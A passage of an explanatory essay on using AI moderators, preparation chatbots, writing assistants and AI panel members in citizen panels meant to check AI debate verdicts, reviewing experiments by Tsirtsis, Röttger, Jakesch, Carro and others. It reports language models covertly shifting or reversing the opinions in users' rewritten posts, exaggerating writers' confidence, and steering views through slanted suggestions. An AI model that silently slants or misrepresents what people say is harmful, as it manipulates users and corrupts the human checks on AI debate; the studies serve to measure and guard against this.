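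Part of the improvement may have come more from agreement than from accuracy. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, so two right votes and one wrong one counted as a failure. AI help more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote, and groups that had it sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement. A moderator that only persuaded dissenters to join the majority would raise the success rate wherever the majority was right. The share of individual votes for the best candidate would show how much of the gain remains without this effect.

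The two experiments differ in group size, model, timing and the use of a devil's advocate, so we can't say for certain why only one moderator helped. Another difference seems particularly relevant to questions of value. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional attributes, so once the group had shared the facts, it only had to count. In the city task, participants had to decide for themselves how much humid weather or friendly residents should matter.

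A panel on the voting age is closer to the city task. An AI moderator could probably help by getting a quiet member to mention that Austria lets 16-year-olds vote, or that apprentices pay tax. But members would still have to weigh those facts against their doubts about maturity, and neither experiment shows that a moderator helps people weigh facts better.

In the hiring experiment, a moderator that did not know the answer raised the success rate by 24 percentage points through summaries, nudges and objections. Córdova and colleagues could call this an improvement because the task had an answer key. On the voting age, the same interventions might move a similar share of groups from "no" to "yes", and nobody could tell from the result whether the moderator had helped them think or had steered them. The devil's advocate objections are the riskiest of the three interventions, because the model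 would choose which neglected argument to present and might choose the one that an AI debater would also favour.

### A chatbot before the discussion

One way to avoid these problems is to use AI only before the discussion, to prepare people for it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid health coverage, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

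Everyone first read a short neutral briefing. For the next seven minutes, a third of the groups watched an unrelated video. Another third wrote about printed questions on their view, what they knew and what they assumed, and how an opponent might reason. In the remaining groups, each member discussed the same questions with a chatbot built on Gemma, an openly available Google model. All groups then talked by text for ten minutes without AI.

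The chatbot's instructions barred it from arguing for or against the policy, praising or criticising the participant's position, or trying to make anyone less extreme. It answered in two or three sentences and had no access to the web. It could ask people to explain step by step how a policy would work, which often reveals that they understand it less well than they thought. It could also present them directly with one opposing consideration.

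The main outcome was a version of the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists devised in 2003 from Habermas's ideas about how people ought to argue. It has seven parts:

- engagement, or whether a message responds to what others said (0 or 1);
- level of justification, from a bare opinion to two complete arguments (0 to 3);
- content of justification, or whether the reasons appeal to a group's interests, the common good or the needs of the worst off;
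- respect for the groups that the policy affects (0 to 2);
- respect for other people's proposals (0 to 2);
- respect for counterarguments, from ignoring them to valuing them (0 to 3);
- constructiveness, or whether the writer looks for a compromise (0 to 2).

A message that acknowledges the benefits of facial recognition, explains why live scanning goes too far and proposes searches with a warrant scores high, while "I'm against it" scores low. A group's result is the average total score of its relevant messages.

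Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected alone. Unaided reflection made no detectable difference. The chatbot groups' gain over the video groups was 0.23 index points per message, or about one point every four messages. This gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. In the 88 groups where everyone began on the same side or neutral, the chatbot made no difference, and members became more extreme in all three conditions, as Sunstein's law predicts.

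Gemma both prepared the participants and scored their messages. If it taught people to write in a style that it rates highly, the index would rise without any real improvement, which is another case of the shared-error problem. Li and colleagues also had a larger Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score all the messages, and the two models' group scores correlated at 0.88. But two models from the same company could favor the same style. Human raters scored 108 messages, and their totals correlated with Gemma's at 0.70, but their scores for respect for groups had almost no correlation with Gemma's. With only 36 messages from each condition, the sample was far too small to show whether people would also have rated the chatbot's groups higher.

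The index also measures how people argue, not whether their conclusion is sound. A panel can politely acknowledge every counterargument and still overestimate how much adolescent brain development matters.

### Influence that arrives earlier

Li and colleagues measured how opinions shifted by asking for each participant's view on a seven-point scale at the start, after the preparation and after the discussion. Over the whole session, participants moved about a third of a point against both facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement, and didn't move on public broadcasting. Neither the direction nor the total size of the changes differed detectably between conditions.

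The groups did differ in when people changed their ratings. During the seven minutes of preparation, 30.1% of those who talked to the chatbot changed their rating, compared with 23.0% of those who reflected alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. Almost 14% of the chatbot's users switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral, about twice the share in either of the other conditions. The video watchers caught up by changing more during the discussion.

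Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the chatbot doesn't systematically steer people, though they add that even a carefully neutral AI could do so unintentionally. The data are reassuring about large effects but less informative about moderate ones, because each policy had only about 130 participants per condition. Assuming individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about 0.3 points, nearly as large as the whole shift on facial recognition. Correlated answers within groups would widen it further. Pooling the three policies gives more precision but could hide steering in opposite directions on different policies.

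Similar totals can also come from different sources. The video watchers changed their minds mostly while talking to two other people, whose arguments differed from group to group. More of the chatbot users' change happened while they were talking to the chatbot, and all 384 of them used the same model. If that model tends to raise the same objection with everyone, its influence won't average out over groups, and it could push people in the same direction that an AI debater leans.

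One published example shows how an idea from the chatbot can enter a discussion held without AI. A participant who supported the Medicaid requirement told the chatbot that health is the source of wealth. The chatbot replied that people may need to be healthy to work, and asked how that fitted with the principle that they should contribute before receiving help. The participant called the question "somewhat circular". Later, in the group, the same person said that the policy might unfairly hurt people whose health prevented them from working, and finished the session less supportive of it. The objection drew partly on the participant's own remark, and it is a sensible one that another member might have raised anyway. But the other two members heard it as a fellow citizen's view and could not know that an AI system had prompted it.

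Keeping AI out of the discussion therefore gives partial protection. The chatbot can't read out a proposed split, call for a show of agreement or write most of the text the group sees. Other members can challenge whatever it suggested, and someone may bring an argument it would never have raised. But nobody else in the group sees the private conversations, whereas everyone can see and dispute what a moderator says in a shared chat. Participants mostly rated the chatbot as neutral, but each of them saw only one conversation, so their ratings can't rule out a consistent lean. The ratings of the charity moderators can't rule one out either.

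The chatbot may also have increased exposure to other AI systems. When people asked it a factual question, it suggested searching for the answer, and its users were more likely than the others to report looking things up during the study. The survey question covered both search engines and other AI models. A panel member who follows that suggestion today may well read an AI-written summary of the arguments for votes at 16.

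So far, the chatbot's benefit doesn't seem to justify this risk in a check on AI debate. The chatbot improved the way people argued, but the check compares the debate verdict with their final private ratings, which moved about as far and in the same direction without it. Unaided reflection left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, but that difference had disappeared by the end of the discussion. A researcher who wants panel members to prepare could therefore give them the printed questions instead of the chatbot.

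## AI that rewrites what participants say

People in an online discussion often write hastily, and some write in a second language. An AI system that polished every message before the others read it could keep a group from ignoring good points that are clumsily worded. LinkedIn offered its users a similar tool for more than two years. On a panel, though, such a tool would change what members learn about each other's opinions. If it made every message slightly more favourable to votes at 16, members would overestimate the support for the idea and might move towards it themselves.

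### Shifts in the rewritten text

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured how rewriting changes the opinion in a text. They tested nine language models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The models improved Twitter posts on six topics, such as feminism and climate change, and turned single-sentence arguments on eight topics, such as gun control, into posts. Both sets included abortion, for 13 topics in all. The researchers instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

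Tsirtsis and colleagues used embeddings to score opinions, as the developers of the Habermas Machine had. The original texts were labelled as for or against each topic. A program averaged the embeddings of the texts on each side, then compared each new text with the two averages to give it a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The final score combined the results of five such programs, with more weight on the more accurate ones, and agreed with the labels for 87% of the posts and 90% of the arguments.

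A rewrite's bias is its score minus the original's score. One writer remarked, with a feminist hashtag, that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made a person ugly. In a Llama model's rewrite, the writer was "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. Comparing each rewrite with its own original can reveal a bias that is the same in every group, which the Habermas Machine's bias test could not do.

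The main analysis covered only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side, since people would probably reject a text that contradicted them. On the six topics with Twitter posts, Gemma 3 12B shifted texts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Tsirtsis and colleagues also counted rewrites that switched sides, which are easier to interpret than small changes in score. The table shows these for one model from each family. The first number is the percentage of texts against the topic that became in favour, and the second is the percentage of texts in favour that became against.

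| Topic | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61 / 0 | 52 / 1 | 59 / 1 | 30 / 1 | 19 / 1 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57 / 6 | 47 / 2 | 50 / 3 | 22 / 3 | 15 / 1 |
| Gun control | 32 / 0 | 28 / 2 | 32 / 3 | 18 / 2 | 21 / 1 |
| Abortion (posts) | 17 / 2 | 16 / 3 | 17 / 4 | 7 / 3 | 6 / 1 |
| Death penalty | 0 / 22 | 1 / 21 | 2 / 23 | 1 / 17 | 2 / 11 |
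| Atheism | 1 / 19 | 2 / 17 | 4 / 19 | 2 / 5 | 4 / 2 |

Some reversals were blatant. One model turned a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder into a post with the hashtag #ProChoice.

The model families differ in how often they reverse a text, but hardly in the direction. On nine of the 13 topics, the more common direction of reversal was the same for all nine models. On the other four (atheism, Donald Trump, cloning and school uniforms), it differed for only one or two models. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the models are similar because they learned from largely the same internet text, which could also help explain why models share so many factual errors.

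This limits what an organiser can gain by changing supplier. Replacing Gemma with GPT-5.6 Luna would usefully cut the reversals of anti-feminist posts by more than two-thirds. But if the AI debaters lean the same way as most models, a mediator from another company will probably lean that way too. Giving each discussion group a different model wouldn't help much either, because biases in the same direction don't partly cancel out the way those of separate human moderators do.

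Asking models for their opinions is an unreliable way for an organiser to screen them for bias in rewriting. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement on every topic and scored the statements in the same way. The more favourable a model's statements, the more its rewriting tended to shift texts in favour, but the correlation was only 0.41, so the stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in bias. The models' own statements were favourable to atheism, for example, but their rewriting mostly shifted posts against it. A model that gives a balanced answer about the voting age could therefore still slant what members write about it.

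The atheism result may have occurred because the models soften mockery, though the experiment didn't test this. Many of the sample posts in favour of atheism mock religion, so softening them would make them more respectful of faith. One post said that Jesus "wasn't real", and Gemma's version said that his story continues to inspire people. Softening could also explain some of the other shifts, if the posts against feminism or climate science were ruder than those in favour. Rewriting would then weaken whichever side argues more harshly, regardless of the model's political bias.

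The scores also have weaknesses. They come from software, and some of the embedding models belong to the same families as the models they scored. The software may also score a friendly tone as support. The scores do track opinion to some extent, since they moved in the expected directions when Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views. But no human readers judged the rewrites, and the posts were about ten years old.

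### Human readers' impressions

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from human readers of a related distortion in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, from bullet points or from a numerical rating alone. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them.

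The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100. The average distortion over all the scales was about half as large when the AI system had the writer's full paragraph as when it had only a rating. The three models again had similar average distortions, at 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points, and no two models ever differed significantly in direction.

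Rewriting that makes everyone seem more extreme would mislead a panel even if it affected both sides equally and so favoured neither answer. This is a different problem from the directional bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues found. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. A panel member with doubts about votes at 16 would therefore seem much surer than they were, and the others would have less reason to explore those doubts.

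Having writers review the AI version is a weak safeguard. They edited it only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Most said in a survey that they didn't want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme, but they approved texts that did. Members of a panel have more at stake and might read more carefully before sending a message to people they are about to argue with.

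Rewriting also affected readers' opinions. In another experiment with 7,996 people, AI paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the writer's position than human paragraphs did. This difference was 2.9 points for the AI paragraphs that had most distorted the writer's image, and zero for those that had distorted it least.

### How a small bias can grow in a group

Tsirtsis and colleagues also built a mathematical model of what happens when people keep reading and responding to rewritten messages. It extends a standard model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Opinions again run from 0 to 1. If a member's opinion is *x*, the others read a text that expresses

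*mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

where *v* is the opinion that the AI system treats as neutral and *m*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much of the original opinion survives. A text that already expresses *v* stays the same, and every other text moves towards *v*.

In each round, members form a new opinion by mixing their initial opinion, with weight *L*, and the average opinion that the others appear to hold, with weight 1 − *L*. A high *L* describes a stubborn person. Replacing the apparent opinions with the formula for rewritten texts gives

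new opinion = *L* × (initial opinion) + (1 − *L*)*m* × (others' true average) + (1 − *L*)(1 − *m*) × *v*

The three weights add up to 1. The last term is what the equation would contain if the group had an extra member whose opinion stayed at *v* whatever anyone argued. Everyone gives this unseen member some weight.

Suppose all members start at 0.5 on votes at 16, with *L* = 0.3, *m* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.8. The weights are 0.30 for the initial opinion, 0.63 for the other members and 0.07 for the AI system. In a group of five, each of the four other members has a weight of about 0.16, more than twice that of the AI system. In a group of 13, each of the 12 others has about 0.05, so the AI system has more influence than any one of them.

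A single rewrite turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a shift of 0.03. To find where the group settles, set the new opinion equal to the old one:

*x* = 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.63*x* + 0.07 × 0.8

This gives 0.37*x* = 0.206, so *x* is about 0.557. The group has moved by 0.057, almost twice the shift in a single text. The bias builds up because members who have moved a little write slightly more favourable messages, and the AI system shifts those messages again.

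More generally, if all members are equally stubborn and everyone exerts as much influence as they receive, the final shift in the average equals the average shift from one rewrite multiplied by

(1 − *L*) / (1 − *m*(1 − *L*))

In the example, this factor is 0.7 / 0.37, or 1.89. It exceeds 1 only when *m*(1 − *L*) is greater than *L*, that is, when members give more weight to the others' true opinions than to their own starting point. With *L* = 0.7, the same group would settle at 0.512 and shift less than half as much as it would with a single text.

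A shift of 0.057 can change more votes than its size suggests, because discussion in this model also pulls members' opinions together. If the initial opinions are spread around an average of 0.5 and members weigh everyone equally, a member who starts at 0.35 ends at about 0.46 without AI and votes "no". With AI, the same member ends at 0.51 and votes "yes", as does everyone else who started above roughly 0.31. A panel that would have split evenly could therefore produce a large "yes" majority.

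A short deliberation may end well before the group settles. In the example, each round moves the average only 37% of the remaining distance to its final value, so the average is 0.521 after one round, 0.534 after two, 0.543 after three and 0.551 after five. Groups using the Habermas Machine saw two sets of drafts per question, and groups in the charity experiment talked for five minutes. After a single round, members' opinions have moved less than the rewritten texts.

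An *L* of 0.3 is also probably too low for one session. It implies that discussion removes 70% of the differences between members, but participants in the Habermas Machine's sessions reported no change of view in about 60% of rounds. People who take part in public discussion for months could change their views more.

The example also assumes that every message passes through the AI system, that members take the texts at face value, and that they average opinions without weighing reasons. The formula pulls all texts towards one point, which makes the most extreme ones milder, whereas Röttger and colleagues found that AI versions seemed more extreme on average.

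Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on real social networks. On a Twitter network of about 81,000 users, they let 60% of users edit their posts with Gemma and estimated its effect from the rewrites they had collected, without assuming a straight-line formula. In the setting with the largest effect, the average opinion on abortion had shifted after 100 rounds by 8.9 times the average shift from one rewrite. No experiment has yet measured the effect in a real network. The simulated shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI system favoured the smaller side. A small bias can also most easily reverse a panel's majority on such questions and make it agree with a mistaken debate verdict.

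### The writer's own opinion

In that model, rewriting influences only the readers. Experiments on AI-assisted writing show that the AI can also change the writer's opinion.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made GPT-3 argue for social media in some participants' suggestions and against it in others'. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

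People with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the assistant's position in their posts. This partly reflects convenience, since the effect was larger among those who wrote quickly, but it remained among people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. On a numerical scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

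Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said that its suggestions were unbalanced. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments explain the whole effect, because persuasion by argument should build up as people write, and the posts already differed in their first sentences.

In 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger study in Science Advances that found the same pattern on more contentious questions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Scientific American reports that opinions on every topic moved towards the AI system's position, even among people who did not use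 its suggestions.

PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the suggestions shifted users' views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the same arguments as a list did. If that holds on a panel, a slanted writing assistant would do more harm than an equally slanted briefing booklet. It would also be harder to inspect, because each member would see different suggestions.

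*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for how AI suggestions influence even people who reject them. Writers with an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead judged and developed the ideas on the screen. A panel member who was about to write about her apprenticeship might instead respond to a suggestion about brain development. Even if she disagrees with the suggestion, the group may never hear about her apprenticeship.

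These assistants make suggestions while people are still working out what to say, and the experimenters made them strongly one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported its assigned position. An ordinary tool that polishes finished messages is less one-sided and starts from text that already has a point of view, so it probably affects the writer less.

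Using the tool may change a participant's own opinion. Among writers who preferred the AI version in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, about half said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Someone who accepts a more confident text as a better account of their opinion might become more confident. Röttger and colleagues did not ask the writers for their opinions again, so this is a guess. Panel members could rate their position before they use the tool, after they approve the rewritten message, and again after the discussion, which would show how much of any shift came from the tool.

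### Summaries of many contributions

When hundreds of people contribute, organisers may replace the individual messages with a summary. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes two ways a summary can be unfair to a group of speakers: inclusion bias, which means leaving out what they said, and hallucination bias, which means misrepresenting it. Readers could catch misrepresentations by checking the summary against the original remarks, but to catch omissions they would have to read all of them.

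The same paper cites a study in which three small models, GPT-2, BART and T5, favoured left-of-centre posts when they summarised opinions from social media. Those models are far older and weaker than today's, so their results are weak evidence of the size or direction of the bias in a current system. The study does show that a summary can lean politically even though every opinion in it came from a real person.

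Newer evidence is more about people with minority views than about political sides. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that summaries from every model it tested were worse at representing people who thought they held a minority view than at representing everyone else.

Some of this gap is unavoidable, because even a fair short summary of 1,000 opinions will describe a point that ten people made less fully than the views of the main camps. The harm depends on whether panel members read the summary before they vote. If they do, rare arguments lose much of their chance to persuade anyone. If the organisers publish the summary after a private vote, it can mislead the public but not the panel.

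A summary that favours common arguments could also make the same error as an AI debate. AI debaters may tend to use the arguments that appear most often in their training text. If the best reason for votes at 16 has occurred to few people, the debaters may not raise it, and a summary may drop it even if a panel member does.

### Warnings and instructions

Warning people about the bias is the simplest protection, but it achieved very little in the experiments on assisted writing. Röttger and colleagues took a separate group of 669 writers and showed some of them a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers had to acknowledge the warning before they edited the AI text and again before they chose between the two versions. They edited no more often than writers who saw no warning, and they were just as likely to prefer the AI text. Williams-Ceci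 and colleagues tried a warning before the task and an explanation afterwards, and neither removed the shift in opinions, according to The Transmitter.

Warnings have worked in a different setting. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change their minds. ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who had first read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. An organiser could hardly use such a warning, because it would make members discount sound text as well as slanted text, by an amount that depended on their party.

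Telling the AI system to be faithful is no more reliable. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested already had instructions to preserve meaning. Röttger and colleagues added 113 words telling the AI system to keep the writer's position on the issue, but the exaggeration of that position fell only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

Instructions can, however, create a bias or reverse one. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to add context to posts. They had Grok explain 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against, five times each. Another AI model judged that 35% of Grok's statements about the posts for abortion rights supported the post, compared with more than half of its statements about the posts against. The gap came mainly from one line in X's published instructions, which called for insights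 "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

This lean is the opposite of the one most models showed when rewriting abortion posts, so the similarity between model families holds only while the instructions are neutral. Whoever writes the instructions for a panel's AI system can steer the panel, possibly by accident, and using a different supplier offers no protection if both systems receive the same instructions. In principle, an organiser could use this to cancel a bias. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to support conservative views, its shift in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. But how strong the instruction must be would differ from topic to topic, and working that out for the voting age would require a trustworthy way to score texts on that question.

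Röttger and colleagues had more success by generating several versions and selecting one. They used readers' ratings from the first experiment to train two models. One predicts what position readers will see in an AI text, and the other uses only the writer's bullet points to predict what position they would see in the writer's own paragraph. The system then picks the version for which the two predictions are closest. This reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4.

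Writers preferred the more faithful texts to their own paragraphs 49% of the time, compared with 59% for ordinary AI texts, probably because the faithful texts also seemed less confident and less clear. A researcher checking a debate verdict can accept this drop in preference, though a company that sells writing tools has a reason to avoid it. But the method needed ratings of about 10,000 paragraphs and removed only about half of the exaggeration. For most panels, it would be cheaper and safer to let members read each other's original words and to use AI only to translate for those who need it, with the original beside the translation.

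## People and AI systems as joint judges of a debate

Researchers have mostly tested AI mediators, moderators and writing tools on groups that had no AI debate to judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2026, combined debate and deliberation in experiments with 507 human judges. Most of them read a debate between two AI systems and picked a side, and some then discussed it with other people or with AI systems before answering again. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could measure whether discussion made the judges more accurate.

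### Ten topics and two groups of judges

Carro and colleagues looked for topics that most people could guess about but few had expertise in. They chose supersonic aircraft, 3D printing of organs, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models, exascale supercomputers, images of black holes, and planets around other stars. For each topic they wrote a general true statement and a general false one, followed by ten pairs of narrower statements.

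The general question about supersonic aircraft is whether humans have built planes that can reach the speed of sound. One of the narrower pairs of statements is about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest because such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks that supersonic planes never existed will probably choose the false statement too.

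Participants first chose between the two general statements, and the researchers grouped them by whether they chose the true or the false one. To keep the two groups roughly equal, the researchers removed responses at random where necessary. Each participant then picked a narrower statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and answered again. People's general and narrower answers matched only 67% of the time, so the grouping was a fairly loose guide to their views on the narrower questions.

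Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time in each round, so neither had the last word. Each debater had to argue consistently with the general statement on its side. In the supersonic debate, one side cited Concorde's passenger service, and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

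There were three main conditions:

- A single judge read the debate and answered alone.
- Members of a human panel answered alone, then discussed the question by text in groups of two to four for 3 to 10 minutes. One of the researchers moderated with neutral prompts written in advance.
- In a mixed panel, one person answered alone and then joined a chat with two AI systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers assigned one AI system to each side of the question.

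They didn't tell panel members whether the others in the chat were people or AI systems.

### Accuracy after debate and after discussion

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last two rows, the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three afterwards and used each group's majority answer.

| Condition | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
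|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Human panel | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Person in a mixed panel | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority of three independent votes | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

After correction for multiple tests, the gains from debate were significant for single judges and for both kinds of voting (p = 0.028 each). The 11-point gain in human panels was not significant (p = 0.118), nor was the smaller gain in mixed panels. Neither kind of discussion produced a significant change.

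The differences in the table between the gains from debate for single judges and for members of the two kinds of panel are probably mostly chance, because everyone followed the same procedure until the discussion began. Together, the 324 people went from 48.5% correct before the debate to 58.6% after it. If their answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 5 to 16 points. Debate therefore helped, but 10 points is a better estimate of its effect than the 16 points for single judges alone.

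This benefit seems to require an opponent. In another condition, people questioned one AI adviser that argued for a single answer, which was wrong about half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

Single judges who started with the false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the true belief. Guessing again could explain the first group's improvement, but it would have pulled the second group down towards 50%. Neither group's change is significant by itself, and the judges with the false belief still scored below the 50% expected from guessing after the debate.

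The discussions changed few answers. In the human panels, six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, out of 127. In the mixed panels, nine switched to the right answer and six away from it, out of 105. With so few switches, discussion could still improve accuracy by about 5 points in human panels or 10 in mixed ones. People's confidence rose by about 5 points in both kinds of panel. On a question of value, a researcher would see that rise but could not check whether accuracy had improved.

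Discussion probably added so little partly because the members had all just read the same 600 words and knew little else about the subject. Members of a panel on the voting age would have more to tell each other, because an apprentice, a parent and a teacher each know something that the debate left out.

In the mixed panels, the AI systems' opening arguments were also ready before the person arrived, and each system argued for its assigned side, so the person was in effect reading a second short debate. An AI member that could choose its own side might have had more influence, but it could also have pushed many panels in the same direction.

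### Independent votes

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains of any method with several judges. The arithmetic of majorities explains much of this. If three people answer independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

The majority's accuracy is higher than individual accuracy when individual accuracy is above 50%, and lower when it is below 50%. For example, if individual accuracy rises by 13 points, from 45% to 58%, the majority's accuracy rises by about 19 points, from 42.5% to 61.9%. The experiment's results match this pattern almost exactly. People in the voting groups improved by 13 points individually, and their majorities improved by 19.4 points.

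Voting also ended up no more accurate than discussion. Majorities were right 62.5% of the time after the debate, and members of human panels were right 62.2% of the time after talking. With only 72 voting groups, the margin of error on the voting figure is about 11 percentage points. The voting groups also reused answers from the other conditions, so they don't provide independent evidence that debate works.

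Voting takes less effort than discussion and prevents members from influencing each other, but it can't correct an error that most voters share. The same formula that shows voting makes a well-informed group more accurate also shows that it makes a misinformed group less accurate. In the groups where most members had started with the false general belief, the majority was right 19.4% of the time before the debate and only 41.7% after it.

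Confidence helped somewhat in deciding whose answer to trust. After the debate, single judges and members of human panels were right 61.3% of the time, while those who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74.0% of the time. This might not hold for a debate about the voting age, because someone who is very sure that 16-year-olds should vote may have thought about it carefully or may just have strong feelings.

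### Panels made up only of AI systems

Carro and colleagues also ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges. These judges answered most questions correctly before seeing a debate (Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was right 85.3% of the time), so the researchers created disagreement by instructing each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. They then formed panels of three or seven judges in which one belief had a majority of one. The majority held the true belief in half the panels and the false one in the rest.

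Every member of a uniform panel was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. In uniform panels of three, members whose answer was in the minority after the debate switched during the discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for members in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority members switched 53.8% of the time and majority members 5.1%.

Requiring panels to agree also reduced accuracy significantly, from 49.0% to 44.0%. However, the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. These panels made up 4.1% of the total and could account for much of the fall, so the evidence for conformity is stronger than the evidence that it reduced accuracy.

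The diverse panels had members drawn at random from five models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and given different demographic profiles. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy rose by a little under 4 points in diverse three-member panels and fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in uniform seven-member panels, but neither change was statistically significant. Making panels larger did not reliably improve their final accuracy, whether they were uniform or diverse.

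In uniform panels, members in the minority tended to abandon right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The reverse was true in diverse panels of seven, where members in the minority corrected wrong answers 27.8% of the time and abandoned right ones 11.1% of the time.

These results suggest that an organiser who wants AI members on a panel should use several different models. But Carro and colleagues changed the models and the demographic profiles together, so they can't say which helped. The diverse panels also started out more accurate, partly because some members held less firmly to the false belief they had been given. Since the models knew many of the facts, a discussion among them offered several chances for one of them to state the truth.

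On a question like the voting age, where the models have no stored fact to recall, they may share a leaning, like those Tsirtsis and colleagues found in rewritten posts. Mixing models would do little to correct a shared leaning.

AI judges can favor whichever case they read first. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the correct answer came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. This bias is easy to detect even without an answer key, so a researcher could test for it in a debate about the voting age by swapping the order of the cases and checking whether the verdict changes.

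### Differences from a panel that checks a verdict

The panels in this experiment discussed a debate they had just read. This design shows whether discussion improves a verdict, but checking a verdict requires a panel that reaches its conclusion independently of the debate. If a skilful debater has misled every member, their later agreement with the verdict is very weak evidence that it is right. The members of a checking panel should therefore not see the debate or learn its verdict.

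Recchia and colleagues tested a related problem with 192 people who knew that the AI system they were consulting was usually but not always right. Half of them had to read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made no difference to overall accuracy, but it helped when the system was wrong. Reading both arguments seems to protect people against the mistakes of an AI system they trust, though the benefit was too small or too rare to raise overall accuracy.

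Carro and colleagues also gave participants only 3 to 10 minutes for discussion, with no briefing and no experts to question, and told them not to look anything up. Short discussions among people who know little about quantum computers produced no gain, but that is weak evidence about what a weekend of deliberation like America in One Room achieves.

The questions were factual, and the researchers deliberately picked subjects on which people's beliefs were weak. A judge who learns that Concorde carried passengers has a good reason to change their answer. On a question like the voting age, judges may disagree about values even when they accept the same facts. Beliefs based on values are probably harder to change, and a change is harder to interpret.

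Finally, Claude Sonnet 4 comes from the same developer as the debater, which raises the question of whether it contaminated the mixed panels. The experiment can't answer this because the researchers assigned each AI member's side at random. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore argued for the false statement about as often as for the true one, so any leaning it shared with the debater would have had little consistent effect.

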